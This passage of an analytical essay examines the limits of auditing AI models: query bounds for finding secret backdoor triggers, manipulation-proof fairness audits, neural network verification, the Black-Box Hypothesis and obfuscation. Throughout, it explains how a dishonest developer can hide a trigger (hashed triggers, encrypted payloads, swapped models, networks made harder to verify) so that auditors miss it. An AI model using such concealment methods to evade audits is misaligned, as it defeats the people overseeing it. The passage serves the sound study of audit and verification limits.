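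That result is more useful to someone who wants to steal a model than to an auditor looking for a backdoor. Suppose a neuron is off for every input except those containing a trigger. If no query contains the trigger, the recovered copy can match the original on every input without it and still lack the backdoor. An auditor who knows that a layer has 128 neurons and has found 127 knows that one is missing, but an auditor who has to infer the width from queries may conclude that the layer has 127. Carlini and colleagues could check their copies against the true weights, but a black-box auditor cannot.

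These results are far from recovering a large language model. The classifier with 1.2 million parameters is more than 25,000 times smaller than the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The attacks also depend on changing an input slightly and measuring the effect precisely, but a language model's user can only swap tokens and usually sees sampled text. Many language models also use smooth activation functions, which have no bends for the attacks to find, although Shen and colleagues cite recent work on extracting networks with other activation functions.

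### Questions that no table of outputs settles

Even a perfect copy of the function may respond differently to further training. Consider two files for the small network a·max(0, b·x), one with a = 1 and b = 1, the other with a = 10 and b = 0.1. For every x they give the same output, which is 1 when x = 1. Now train both to output 2 at x = 1, using one step of gradient descent (the standard method, which changes each weight in proportion to its gradient) with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.001. The rule adds 0.001·b to a and 0.001·a to b:

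first file: a = 1.001, b = 1.001, output ≈ 1.002

second file: a = 10.0001, b = 0.11, output ≈ 1.100

The second file's output has moved about fifty times as far, and the auditor could not have told from the complete table for the original function which file they had. Compression can also separate the files. Rounding every weight to the nearest quarter leaves the first unchanged but turns the second into a network that always outputs zero. The example proves only that networks with the same outputs can respond differently to these changes, not how much two realistic language models with the same outputs would differ.

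Outputs also leave a model's training history open, since a model that never recites a patient's record may still have seen it.

Fine-tuning matters in practice because, as Casper and colleagues report, a small number of new examples can bring back harmful abilities that developers had tried to remove. They list three ways outsiders get the chance to fine-tune a model: somebody leaks the weights, as with the image generator Stable Diffusion; the developer publishes them, as with Llama 2; or the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, as with GPT-3.5. In all three cases people will use the fine-tuned versions, so someone who believes that only behaviour matters has no reason to ignore how those versions behave.

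They could instead define an input as a training set together with a prompt. The model's response to fine-tuning would then be a behavioural property of the larger system, and a larger table would settle it. But there are 10^500,000 possible training sets of 1,000 examples with 100 tokens each, and filling in any row means fine-tuning the model, which a black-box auditor cannot do. The principle that only behaviour matters still holds under this definition, but it no longer supports the claim that querying the original model is enough.

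If the developer keeps the weights private and doesn't sell fine-tuning, an auditor of the current product can reasonably leave out how the model would behave if its weights were changed. This assumes that nobody will steal the weights, which the auditor can't test by querying the model.

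## How many queries it takes to find a rare behaviour

Nobody can record a language model's reply to every possible prompt, so an auditor has to draw conclusions from a tiny sample. A few thousand queries can be enough to measure an error rate but useless for finding a hidden trigger.

### Random queries

Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction ε of the prompts in a distribution D. A prompt drawn at random from D misses the behaviour with probability 1 − ε. The draws are independent, so m of them all miss it with probability

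(1 − ε)ᵐ

If a behaviour occurs on one in 1,000 prompts (ε = 0.001), it first appears after 1,000 queries on average, but an auditor who stops at 1,000 has a 37% chance of having missed it. Srivastava (2026) calculates in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that a 95% chance of detection takes about 3,000 queries and a 99% chance about 4,600. The number of queries grows in proportion to 1/ε. For a behaviour that occurs once in a billion prompts, a 95% chance takes about three billion queries, or almost a year at 100 queries per second. If the behaviour never appears in a sample, the same calculation gives an upper limit on ε, but only for prompts from D.

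### Searching for a secret trigger

An auditor can use each reply to choose the next prompt, rather than choosing prompts at random. This does not help the auditor find a trigger of k random bits if the model behaves normally until it receives exactly that string.

To see why, suppose each query tests one string. Until the auditor hits the trigger, every reply is the one that the clean model would have given, so the replies contain no information about the secret beyond the strings they rule out. An auditor with a fixed strategy will therefore work through the same list of guesses whatever the secret is. If the strategy involves coin tosses, the same holds for each possible result of the tosses. The secret is equally likely to be any of the 2ᵏ strings, so the probability that it is among the first m guesses is at most

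m / 2ᵏ

An auditor who sends a billion queries has about a 0.1% chance of finding a 40-bit trigger and about a 3 × 10⁻³⁰ chance of finding a 128-bit one. This limit is information-theoretic and does not depend on any cryptographic assumption.

The auditor needs fewer queries if one prompt can test several strings. A 40-bit string is ten hexadecimal characters long, and a prompt of 1,009 such characters contains 1,000 overlapping strings of that length. If the model reacts to the trigger anywhere in a prompt, a billion prompts arranged to avoid repeating strings could cover about 91% of all 40-bit strings. But even with a million strings per prompt, a billion prompts would have only about a 3 × 10⁻²⁴ chance of finding a 128-bit trigger.

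An auditor needs far fewer queries if the output shows when part of a trigger is correct. A 128-bit trigger has 16 bytes, each with 256 possible values. If the output changed visibly whenever one more byte was correct, the auditor could try every value of one byte, keep the one that changed the output, and move on to the next. This would take at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 queries.

A long trigger is therefore hard to find by search only if the model responds to near misses as it does to any other input. If strings close to the trigger make the recipe slightly more likely, as they might in a trained network, an auditor who can see output probabilities could notice the increase long before it affects the text.

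### The number of entries that matter

Impagliazzo and colleagues give a general rule, which they trace to 1991 work by Noam Nisan. Some complete tables meet a given requirement and others fail it. The requirement's sensitivity at a particular table is the number of entries that would each reverse the result if changed alone. If a requirement has sensitivity s at some table, checking it takes on the order of s queries.

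Suppose a model passes, but changing any one of s entries in its table of inputs and outputs would make it fail. Suppose also that an auditor never fails a good model and catches each of these changes with probability at least two-thirds. The auditor must then read each of the s entries at least two-thirds of the time, because a change to an unread entry is invisible to them. On average, they must therefore read at least 2s/3 entries. Allowing some false alarms lowers the fraction, but the number of queries needed still grows in proportion to s.

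The requirement "gives the same reply to prompts A and B" has sensitivity 2 for a model that passes, and two queries are enough to check it when each prompt has a fixed reply. If a model meets the requirement "never gives output y", changing any entry in its table to y would violate it, so the sensitivity equals the number of possible prompts, which is 10⁵⁰⁰ for the 100-token prompts counted earlier.

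Some requirements that sound like averages also take many queries to check, unless the auditor accepts a margin of error. Suppose the credit-scoring rule with 20 yes-or-no questions must approve at least half of the 1,048,576 possible applications. If it approves exactly half, changing any one of its 524,288 approvals to a refusal makes it fail, so a reliable verdict can take hundreds of thousands of queries. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that every non-trivial requirement that depends only on the number of approvals has a sensitivity of at least half the table's entries for some rule.

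### Averages with a margin of error

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a model makes mistakes on inputs from D. If the true rate is p, the rate in a random sample of m queries typically differs from it by about √(p(1 − p)/m), which is never more than 1/(2√m). Doubling this gives a margin of error of about 1/√m with 95% confidence. So for a margin of t, the auditor needs about

m = 1/t²

A margin of error of one percentage point takes about 10,000 queries, and a margin of 0.1 points takes about a million. The sample size doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, just as a pollster doesn't need a larger sample for a larger country. The same number of queries is enough for the 20-question credit rule and for a language model with 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts.

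This also works for differences between groups. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, study demographic parity, which compares the rates at which two groups receive a favourable decision. Their baseline method samples each group at random and subtracts one rate from the other, which again takes on the order of 1/t² queries. For k groups, Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, give a figure of about k/t² queries, however complicated the model is. An auditor who first reconstructs the model needs about d/t² queries, where d measures the complexity of the family of models it belongs to.

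An auditor who knows that the model is simple can use fewer queries by choosing them instead of sampling at random. For a linear rule, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, Yan and Zhang find the boundary along each feature by repeatedly halving an interval. If each group's features follow a known bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the auditor can then calculate the share of the group on each side of the boundary. With ten features and a margin of one percentage point, Yan and Zhang's formula gives about 250 queries per group, compared with about 10,000 for random sampling. For sufficiently flexible families of models, however, they prove that no method of choosing queries can do much better than random sampling in the worst case.

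Random sampling also protects an auditor against a tool that defeats a fixed query plan, whether by accident or by design. Suppose an auditor testing a tool on 40,000 job applications chooses each query by a fixed rule based on the answers so far. The tool could reject the first 20,000 applicants the rule selects and accept the rest. The auditor's first 20,000 queries would then get the same answers as from a tool that rejects everyone. A random sample of a few dozen applications would almost certainly reveal the difference.

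### Triggers that are rare in tests and common in use

A random sample measures the error rate for the distribution it came from, which may not be the one that matters. Srivastava's preprint, from Johns Hopkins University, is about behaviour that is rare in tests but common in use. One of its examples is a self-driving car tested on data with hardly any snow and then driven only in snowy regions.

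Let ε be the share of triggers among test inputs, δ their share among real inputs, and L the difference in average harm between trigger and other inputs. The auditor wants to estimate the average harm in use. If they draw m random test inputs, Srivastava proves that their expected error, for a safe model or an unsafe one that matches it on everything except triggers, can be at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

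The factor (1 − ε)ᵐ is the probability that the auditor sees no triggers, in which case the two models look the same. With ε = 0.001, δ = 0.5 and L = 1, the bound is about 11 percentage points after 100 queries and 0.6 after 3,000. The proof is sound, but a small bound does not mean that the auditor can estimate the harm in use, because an auditor who has seen how the model responds to triggers still doesn't know how often users will encounter them. The bound doesn't reflect this uncertainty because the proof compares only two models and holds δ fixed.

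An auditor who can choose the inputs would simply test the car in snow. For such auditors, Srivastava therefore scatters the triggers at random, by assigning every input a random number between 0 and 1 and making it a trigger if the number is below ε. However the auditor chooses, each new query then has probability ε of hitting a trigger, and m queries find one with probability at most mε. With ε = 1/2ᵏ, this is the bound for a secret string again. The expected error in estimating harm is at least

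(εL/4)(1 − mε)

This error bound is of order ε because randomly scattered triggers are, on average, as rare in use as in tests. With the same numbers as before and 100 queries, the bound is about 0.02 percentage points, which has little effect on an estimate of an average. Srivastava acknowledges that this construction cannot make triggers common in use. The limit on finding a trigger matters more, since a single trigger violates a "never" requirement.

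Srivastava makes the triggers rare in tests but universal in use with a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, x and π, and is a trigger if applying the function to π gives x. Random test inputs almost never meet this condition. Whoever controls the deployment has the key and can find a matching π for any x, so every real input is a trigger. Srivastava proves that no efficient black-box auditor can tell this model from a safe one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

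Srivastava assumes that the auditor cannot compute the function even in the easy direction, and admits that the result fails without this assumption, because the auditor could then pick any π, compute the matching x and send the pair. The assumption is unusual, since cryptographers normally let everyone compute a one-way function and rely only on the difficulty of reversing it. An auditor who could read the function from the model's weights would find a trigger immediately.

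Even with this restriction, the proof has a gap. RSA, the best-known function of this type, raises a number to a fixed power and keeps the remainder after division by a large number. It therefore maps the number 1 to itself whatever the key, so an auditor who suspected that the model used RSA could send the pair (1, 1) and hit a trigger.

An ordinary password would work better than the trapdoor. Suppose every real input contains a random 128-bit password that the auditor doesn't know, and the model misbehaves whenever it sees the password. Every input in use then triggers the misbehaviour, but test inputs almost never do, and the bound for a secret string applies even to auditors with unlimited computing power. The gap between rare triggers in tests and common ones in use can therefore be information-theoretic, although Srivastava describes it as computational.

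The preprint's last theorem concerns an auditor with white-box access, who has a probe that reads the model's internals and reports whether an input is a trigger. Suppose the probe is right about a fraction α₁ of triggers and α₀ of other inputs, and let γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. To estimate the harm in use to within t, with probability at least 1 − η, Srivastava claims that it is enough to have

18/(γ²t²) × ln(12/η)

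real inputs and the same number of test inputs. For a probe that is right 90% of the time about both kinds of input, a margin of five percentage points and 95% confidence, this comes to about 62,000 of each.

Srivastava concludes that probing "bypasses" the barriers that black-box auditors face, but compares a white-box auditor who receives samples of real inputs with a black-box auditor who does not. A black-box auditor with those samples could run the model on them and average the harm. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for such an average, gives the same guarantee with about 740 queries and no probe. The white-box auditor also knows the probe's accuracy in advance, but measuring how often a probe catches triggers requires examples of triggers, and an auditor who has those has already found the behaviour.

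The formula that corrects for the probe's mistakes is also wrong. If a probe correctly classifies 90% of ordinary inputs and 70% of triggers, and a model causes harm at a rate of 0.3 on both, the formula should return 0.3 for triggers, but it returns 0.4.

Srivastava is right that black-box testing alone cannot guarantee worst-case safety, but this already follows from the bound for a secret string. The preprint does not show that an auditor with a probe would do better than one who has the same inputs and sees only outputs.

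### Results that must survive a change of model

A company could pass an audit and then replace its model with another that gives the same answers to all the auditor's queries. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays within the margin of error for every model the company might switch to. They assume that the auditor knows which family the models belong to, such as linear rules, and that the new model must agree with every recorded answer.

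This guarantee can require many more queries than an ordinary estimate. In a version of their example, every model in the family rejects all applicants from one group, and the other group has 40,000 applicants whom the models can accept or reject in any combination. About two dozen random queries are enough to estimate the second group's acceptance rate to within 25 percentage points with 90% confidence. To guarantee the same margin after the company changes the model, the auditor has to query 20,000 applicants, because the company can change the decision for any applicant the auditor didn't query.

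If the company can use only simple models, the recorded answers restrict the remaining decisions more tightly. Yan and Zhang describe a strategy that needs the fewest queries of any deterministic method. However, they prove under a standard assumption that no efficient algorithm can even reasonably approximate how many queries it needs. They also give a more practical algorithm, but it requires the auditor to train many models of the same kind as the company's.

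In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues examine what happens when the family is flexible enough to produce any pattern of decisions. The gap between two groups' acceptance rates can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2. If the auditor has queried a share a of one group and b of the other, the range of gaps that the company can still produce is

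2 − (a + b)

After the auditor has queried 10% of each group, the range is still 1.8. The formula depends on how many people the auditor chose from each group, not on which ones, so no strategy can beat a random sample with the same proportions.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far the company can push the gap in one direction. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, the audited model approves 500 in each, and the auditor can make 200 queries. After the audit, the company approves everyone in one group and rejects everyone in the other, except where a recorded answer prevents it. If the auditor chose the queries to block as many of these changes as possible, the gap can still grow from 0 to 0.8. If the auditor instead sampled 100 people at random from each group, the gap can typically grow to 0.9. This is compatible with Godinot and colleagues' result because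 the chosen queries leave the company free to push the gap to −1 in the other direction, so the total range is 1.8 in both cases.

Real families of models cannot always produce every pattern of outputs. In experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, Verma and colleagues found less manipulation than their formula gives for a company with unlimited flexibility. Godinot and colleagues tested 500 configurations of linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees on three datasets covering students' exam results, reoffending and income. They queried 10% of each dataset and estimated how much the gap could still change. The more easily a configuration could fit random labels, the more room it left for manipulation. With the most flexible configurations, the gap on the student and income data could still change by almost 2, the full range. On the reoffending data, no configuration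 could fit random labels well, and the effect was smaller.

The configurations that predicted best on new data were mostly easy to audit, so an honest company that only wants accurate predictions will often choose a model that is hard to manipulate. A dishonest company can choose a more flexible configuration, usually losing less than 1% in accuracy. That figure compares the most accurate model in each configuration, so it excludes the further loss from switching to an unfair model, which could be much less accurate. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes demographic parity as the easiest fairness measure to manipulate, because it depends only on the model's decisions and not on how well the model performs for each group.

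Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need either more than black-box access or certificates that a model meets the requirement. Their results support certificates better than extra access. An auditor with the old model's weights would know its fairness gap exactly, but would know nothing about its replacement without a way to check which model the company was using. A fresh random sample after the change would measure the new gap with the usual 1/t² queries, so unannounced repeat audits would remove much of the problem. This assumes that the company answers those queries with the model it uses for real applicants. A company willing to falsify its answers, the kind considered in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), would not do this.

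## Whether reading the weights makes the search easier

An auditor who holds the weights can run the model on their own computers, so the developer can't limit the number of queries. Suppose a model has a 40-bit trigger and each query tests one string. At 100 queries per second, trying all 2⁴⁰ strings takes about 350 years. If the auditor can find the part of the file that checks for the trigger and run only that part a billion times per second, the search takes about 18 minutes. For a 128-bit trigger, the same search would take far longer than the age of the universe. To do better, the auditor has to learn something from the weights without running them on one input after another.

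### Circuit-SAT

A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns n input bits into an output bit. If the prompt has a maximum length and the random draws are fixed, one could in principle write a language model as a very large circuit. A final stage could then compare the model's reply with a forbidden output y and give 1 if they match. The model meets the requirement "never gives output y" exactly when no input makes this circuit output 1.

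With only query access, this is again the search for a secret string, which takes on the order of 2ⁿ queries even for a randomised method. Impagliazzo and colleagues note that a quantum algorithm would still need about 2^(n/2) queries, or 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for n = 128.

An auditor who can see the gates sometimes has a much easier job. If the last gate is an AND and one of its inputs is the negation of the other, the auditor knows without running the circuit that the output is always 0. The general problem, called circuit satisfiability or Circuit-SAT, is to decide from a circuit's description whether some input makes it output 1. Nobody knows an efficient method that works for every circuit. Circuit-SAT is NP-complete, which means a solution is easy to check and every other problem in NP can be translated into it, so an efficient method would prove that P = NP.

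### Verifying neural networks

This difficulty also applies to neural networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete for networks with ReLU neurons, the max(0, ·) units of the earlier examples.

A network with one hidden layer can already encode a logic puzzle. Take a puzzle whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose conditions look like "a or b or not c". This condition fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, so the neuron

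max(0, c − a − b)

outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 otherwise. Give the network one such neuron for each condition and let its first output be 1 minus their sum. For inputs of 0 and 1, this output is 1 exactly when every condition holds.

The network also accepts fractions, and setting every variable to one half would appear to solve any puzzle because no neuron would register a failure. A second output detects fractions by adding up x − max(0, 2x − 1) over all the variables. Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output 1 and the second 0. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 networks of this kind, half of them built from puzzles with no solution, which the organisers use to check verification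 tools for bugs.

A verification tool tries to prove that a network meets a requirement for every input in some region, or to find an input that violates it. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can check it quickly. However, n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Katz and colleagues studied 45 networks from a prototype system that warns drones of collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs, and so up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, but their program considers both states of a ReLU only when it has to. They proved, for example, that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. The inputs are real numbers, such as speeds and courses, so no finite list of test queries could have proved this without further assumptions about the network.

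Many tools save time by calculating a range for each neuron instead. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example of how this can lose precision. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let a network calculate x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ and then add the results. The total is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. A method that keeps only the range of each intermediate result, −2 to 2 in both cases, gives a range of −4 to 4 for the total. It therefore cannot confirm that the total stays below 3, although it does. Such methods never approve a network that violates the requirement, but they often cannot tell whether a network meets it. A tool that must always give an answer has to split the problem into smaller cases, and in the worst case the number of cases grows exponentially.

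The annual neural network verification competition shows which problems specialists consider within reach. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. In 2026, 13 tools took part, on networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest network is an image classifier, and the tools are asked whether small changes to the pixels of a given photograph can change the label. This is much narrower than asking whether any image can produce a forbidden output.

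Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are harder to verify. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers and around 70,000 parameters. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 is more than 400,000 times as large. The entry closest to a chatbot audit concerns harmful medical advice and questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. In that entry, a language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The tools verify only the small network.

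*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) puts the practical limit for verification at roughly ten million parameters and describes all current large language models as effectively unverifiable. Above that size, it reports, verifiers run out of time or produce ranges too wide to be useful. The limit depends on the question, since the competition includes easier questions about larger networks. Memory is also an obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a network's weights between two processors, but found that when a tool divides a problem into cases, the extra variables it stores for each neuron take up more memory than the weights.

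Work on language models therefore restricts the inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that verification is feasible only for sets of prompts with a compact description, such as a grammar, and not for all texts up to a given length. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies how a system the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, closes quotation marks, but the verified part is a component the researchers constructed, not the mechanism the original model had learned. The proof also covers only a declared set of prompts. Neither approach comes close to proving that a commercial chatbot never gives out a nerve agent recipe.

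### The Black-Box Hypothesis

As far as anyone knows, then, a circuit's description does not make it feasible to decide in general whether the circuit ever outputs 1. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, conjecture that this holds for every behavioural property that is hard to decide from queries. Later authors call the conjecture the Black-Box Hypothesis:

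If an efficient algorithm can decide a behavioural property from a circuit's description, an efficient algorithm can also decide it from queries and an upper bound on the circuit's size.

The algorithms may use randomness and make occasional errors. The size bound makes the comparison fair, because anyone who holds the circuit can see its size. If the hypothesis is true, access to the description never makes it feasible to answer a behavioural question about circuits in general that was infeasible without it. The description could still save a great deal of time, since "efficient" covers any polynomial number of steps.

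The idea comes from Rice's theorem of 1951, which concerns programs with no limit on their running time or memory. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for all such programs, any behavioural property that some of them have and others don't. Impagliazzo and colleagues mention two ways to read the theorem. One is that the only thing anyone can do with a program is run it. The other is that deciding any such property is at least as hard as deciding whether a program ever stops.

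Rice's theorem needs a different version for circuits, because circuits always stop and an algorithm can decide any behavioural property of a circuit by trying all 2ⁿ inputs. Replacing "no algorithm" with "no efficient algorithm" in the theorem isn't enough, because running the circuit once decides the non-trivial property "outputs 0 when every input bit is 0". Barak and colleagues therefore exclude properties that a few queries can decide, and conjecture that no efficient algorithm can decide any of the others.

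Proving the hypothesis would also prove that P ≠ NP. If P were equal to NP, an efficient algorithm could solve Circuit-SAT by reading the circuit, but deciding from queries alone whether a circuit ever outputs 1 would still take about 2ⁿ queries. Circuit-SAT would then be a counterexample to the hypothesis. Mathematicians have been trying to prove that P ≠ NP since the 1970s, so nobody expects a proof of the hypothesis soon.

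Chapman and Williams (2021), in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, call it a major open problem and prove versions of it for much weaker analysts. One type of analyst is a circuit with only a fixed number of layers, which cannot work out whether a long string y contains an odd number of ones. For any non-trivial behavioural property, one circuit has it and another lacks it. A third circuit can be built that contains y, counts its ones, and behaves like the first circuit if the count is odd and like the second if it is even. An analyst that could decide the property from the third circuit's description could therefore tell whether the count is odd, which a circuit with a fixed number of layers cannot do.

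This has little bearing on real audits, because such an analyst can't work out a circuit's output on even one input from its description, while real auditors can run the models they hold. The analyst would learn more from one query than from the description.

Disproving the hypothesis also looks hard. Suppose someone had an efficient method that reads a circuit for approving loans and decides whether it approves an odd number of the possible applications. They could use it to solve Circuit-SAT by first applying a known randomised procedure that turns any circuit into a new one. If the original circuit never outputs 1, neither does the new one, and the method would return "even". If the original outputs 1 for some input, the new circuit has a reasonable chance of doing so for exactly one input, in which case the method would return "odd". Repeating this a few times would make the answer reliable.

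Impagliazzo and colleagues extend this argument to other properties with high sensitivity, meaning that changing any one of many entries in the circuit's table of outputs would reverse the verdict. They start from a small circuit with such a table and combine it with the new circuit so that at most one randomly placed entry changes. If the verdict changes, the original circuit must output 1 for some input. They conclude that an efficient method for any property with exponentially high sensitivity at such a table would lead to much smaller circuits for solving Circuit-SAT than anyone knows how to build. They conjecture that the Black-Box Hypothesis is false only if Circuit-SAT is fairly easy.

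The result covers every non-trivial requirement that depends only on the exact number of approvals, such as "approves at least half of all possible applications". An efficient method for checking such a requirement from the description of any circuit would give polynomial-size circuits for Circuit-SAT, so probably none exists. If the auditor accepts a margin of error, a few thousand random queries are enough without the weights.

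### Why perfect obfuscation is impossible

Software companies sometimes obfuscate a program before selling it, which means scrambling it so that customers can run it but not understand it. Barak and colleagues prove that a perfect obfuscator cannot exist. It would turn any program into one that computes the same function, is at most polynomially larger, and is a "virtual black box", meaning that whatever anyone can efficiently work out from the scrambled program, they could also work out from queries. With one, a developer could hand over an obfuscated model and reveal no more than query access would.

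Their proof begins with a pair of programs. Choose two random 128-bit strings, α and β, and define

C(x) = β if x = α, and 0 otherwise

D(P) = 1 if P(α) = β, and 0 otherwise

Program C is like the model with the secret trigger. Program D takes another program P as input, runs P on α and checks whether the result is β.

Suppose an auditor can only query the two programs and wants to know whether C ever outputs anything except 0. They learn this only if they guess α and give it to C, or give D a program that turns α into β. Any program they write without knowing the strings has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of turning α into β. They will almost certainly see only zeros, just as they would if C were replaced with a program Z that always outputs 0.

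An auditor who has the code of C and D can run D on C. The result is 1, whereas running D on Z gives 0 unless β is zero. The auditor then knows that C has a trigger, without having found it. Scrambling C does not prevent this, because D only runs the program it receives, and a scrambled version of C still turns α into β.

Barak and colleagues then merge the two programs into one, with an extra input bit that selects which part to run. A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so the scrambled C might be too long for D to read. For circuits, they therefore change D so that it outputs the bits of α in encrypted form, applies any gate to encrypted bits on request, and reveals α to anyone who submits an encrypted β. An auditor with the description of C can work through its gates one by one with D's help, submit the resulting encrypted β and receive α, the trigger. Someone who can only query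 C doesn't know which gates to request.

This version assumes that one-way functions exist. Nobody has proved that they do, although almost all modern cryptography depends on them. The conclusion about efficient obfuscators doesn't need the assumption, because any such obfuscator could be used to build a one-way function.

The same technique gives a family of circuits, each with a hidden bit. Anyone who holds a circuit from the family, or any other circuit that computes the same function, can efficiently recover the bit. Someone limited to queries can do no better than guess at random, again assuming that one-way functions exist. This refutes the promise version of the Black-Box Hypothesis, in which an algorithm has to be right only about circuits from a specified family. It does not refute the original hypothesis, because an algorithm that recovers the hidden bit may give meaningless answers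 for other circuits.

The promise version is closer to an auditor's situation, since auditors need methods that work on the models developers build, not on every possible circuit. The result proves that access to the code can make it feasible to answer a question about behaviour that would otherwise be infeasible. Under a standard assumption about factoring, the result holds even for circuits with a fixed number of layers whose gates compare a sum with a threshold, much as simple artificial neurons do.

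But Barak and colleagues call their example "somewhat contrived", and it is hard to imagine a developer supplying a program like D that recognises the model's secret. They also stress that their theorem doesn't rule out weaker kinds of obfuscation. The theorem proves that some programs can't be turned into black boxes, but a developer with something to hide needs only one program that conceals it well enough.

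### A trigger stored in clear or as a hash

For the model with the 128-bit trigger s, how much it helps to read the weights depends on how the trigger is stored. Suppose first that the file contains s itself and an instruction to reply with the recipe if the prompt contains s. An auditor who reads the file can copy s into a prompt and confirm the backdoor with a single query.

The string can be just as easy to read in a neural network. For the four-bit trigger 1011, the neuron

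max(0, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2)

outputs 1 for 1011 and 0 for each of the other 15 strings of zeros and ones. A plus sign stands for a 1 in the trigger and a minus sign for a 0, so the weights spell out the trigger. A 128-bit version works in the same way. From outside, finding the string takes about 2¹²⁸ queries, but from inside it takes one look at the right neuron.

Now suppose the developer stores only a hash of s. A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, turns a string into a number. The number is easy to calculate, but the only known way to recover the string from it is to try possible strings. Websites store passwords as hashes for the same reason. The backdoored program hashes every 32-character stretch of the prompt and compares each result with the stored number.

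An auditor who reads this program can see that it checks for a secret string, but not which string would pass. They might still get the recipe by editing the program so that it behaves as if the check had succeeded. A careful developer could prevent this by encrypting the recipe with the secret string as the key. The auditor would then find only an unexplained check and some unreadable data.

Strictly speaking, an auditor couldn't even be sure that the model violates "never gives this output". SHA-256 produces 256-bit numbers, and there are only 2¹²⁸ possible triggers, so a 256-bit number picked at random almost certainly isn't the hash of any of them. If the developer had stored such a number instead of a real trigger's hash, no input would pass the check and the backdoor would never activate. As far as anyone knows, the auditor has no feasible way to tell whether the stored number is a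 trigger's hash.

Despite this uncertainty, an auditor who finds an unexplained comparison with a hash can report it as suspicious and ask what it is for. A query-only auditor would not know that the comparison exists. This advantage depends on recognising the check in the file, but Goldwasser and colleagues construct backdoors whose existence is hidden.

### Records, queries and code

Some auditors have only records of past decisions and can neither read the code nor send queries. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compares what efficient auditors can test with different amounts of access. In its example, a medical board audits a program that predicts each patient's chance of surviving for five years. The board receives patient files with outcomes and has to work out whether the outcomes are real or were generated at random using the program's predicted probabilities.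 If no efficient test can distinguish the two, the predictions are consistent with everything the board can observe.

The board may have one of four levels of access:

| Level | What the board sees |
|---|---|
| No access | Patient files and outcomes |
| Sample access | The program's prediction for each of those patients as well |
| Oracle access | The program's predictions for any patients the board chooses, including invented ones |
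| Code access | The program's full code |

The first two levels correspond to audits of historical records, such as those O'Neil prefers. Oracle access also lets the board query the system, as in a black-box audit. Code access includes all the other levels, because the board can run the code.

Dwork and colleagues prove that queries allow much stronger tests than records do. With sample access, a program only moderately larger than the board's tests can pass all of them, however complicated the true causes of survival are. Under plausible assumptions about which problems are hard, there are cases with oracle access where any program that passes must be far more complex than the tests.

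The advantage comes from using the program's answers to easy questions to check its answers to hard ones. Suppose a program is meant to count the solutions to a puzzle with 50 yes-or-no variables. An auditor who can't count them could ask for the number of solutions with the first variable set to "yes" and the number with it set to "no", check that the two add up to the program's total, and then check each of those answers the same way. Someone with only a record of past puzzles can't ask these follow-up questions.

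Dwork and colleagues present their proven gap between records and queries as the first scientific argument for giving auditors queries rather than only historical predictions. It weakens O'Neil's case for relying on records when the auditor wants to know whether predictions are right, although her audits usually compare how a system treats different groups, which records can show. Their method for building a program that passes every test produces a much larger program when auditors have its code than when they can only query it, but this doesn't prove that auditors gain as much from the code. They also show that a program can be wrong about the true probabilities and still pass every efficient test, even when auditors have its code.

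### Hard circuits and trained models

The hardness results for Circuit-SAT and ReLU networks apply to methods that must work on every circuit or network, including those designed to be difficult. Auditors examine trained models, which may be much easier. The 300-neuron collision networks have about 10⁹⁰ on-off patterns in principle, yet Katz and colleagues proved useful facts about them. Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, and the 2026 competition includes several such networks. The theorems about circuits neither prove nor refute the conjecture that unusual behaviour in a trained network always has an explanation an auditor can find.

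However, a developer can make a trained network harder to verify without changing any of its outputs. Ladner and colleagues describe a tool called Relusplitter that does this by replacing neurons that are always on or always off over the relevant inputs with neurons that can switch, which gives the verifier more cases to consider. In another set of problems in the competition, researchers planted violations that are hard to find with the usual gradient-based searches.

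An auditor who expects only accidental faults can reasonably hope that training rarely produces the hardest cases. There is much less reason for that hope when the developer may be hiding something, because the developer chooses which file the auditor receives.

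## Backdoors that remain hidden from an auditor who holds the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some kinds of model, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, even a test with access to every weight. The proof depends on cryptographic assumptions and on an exact definition of "detect".

### Definitions

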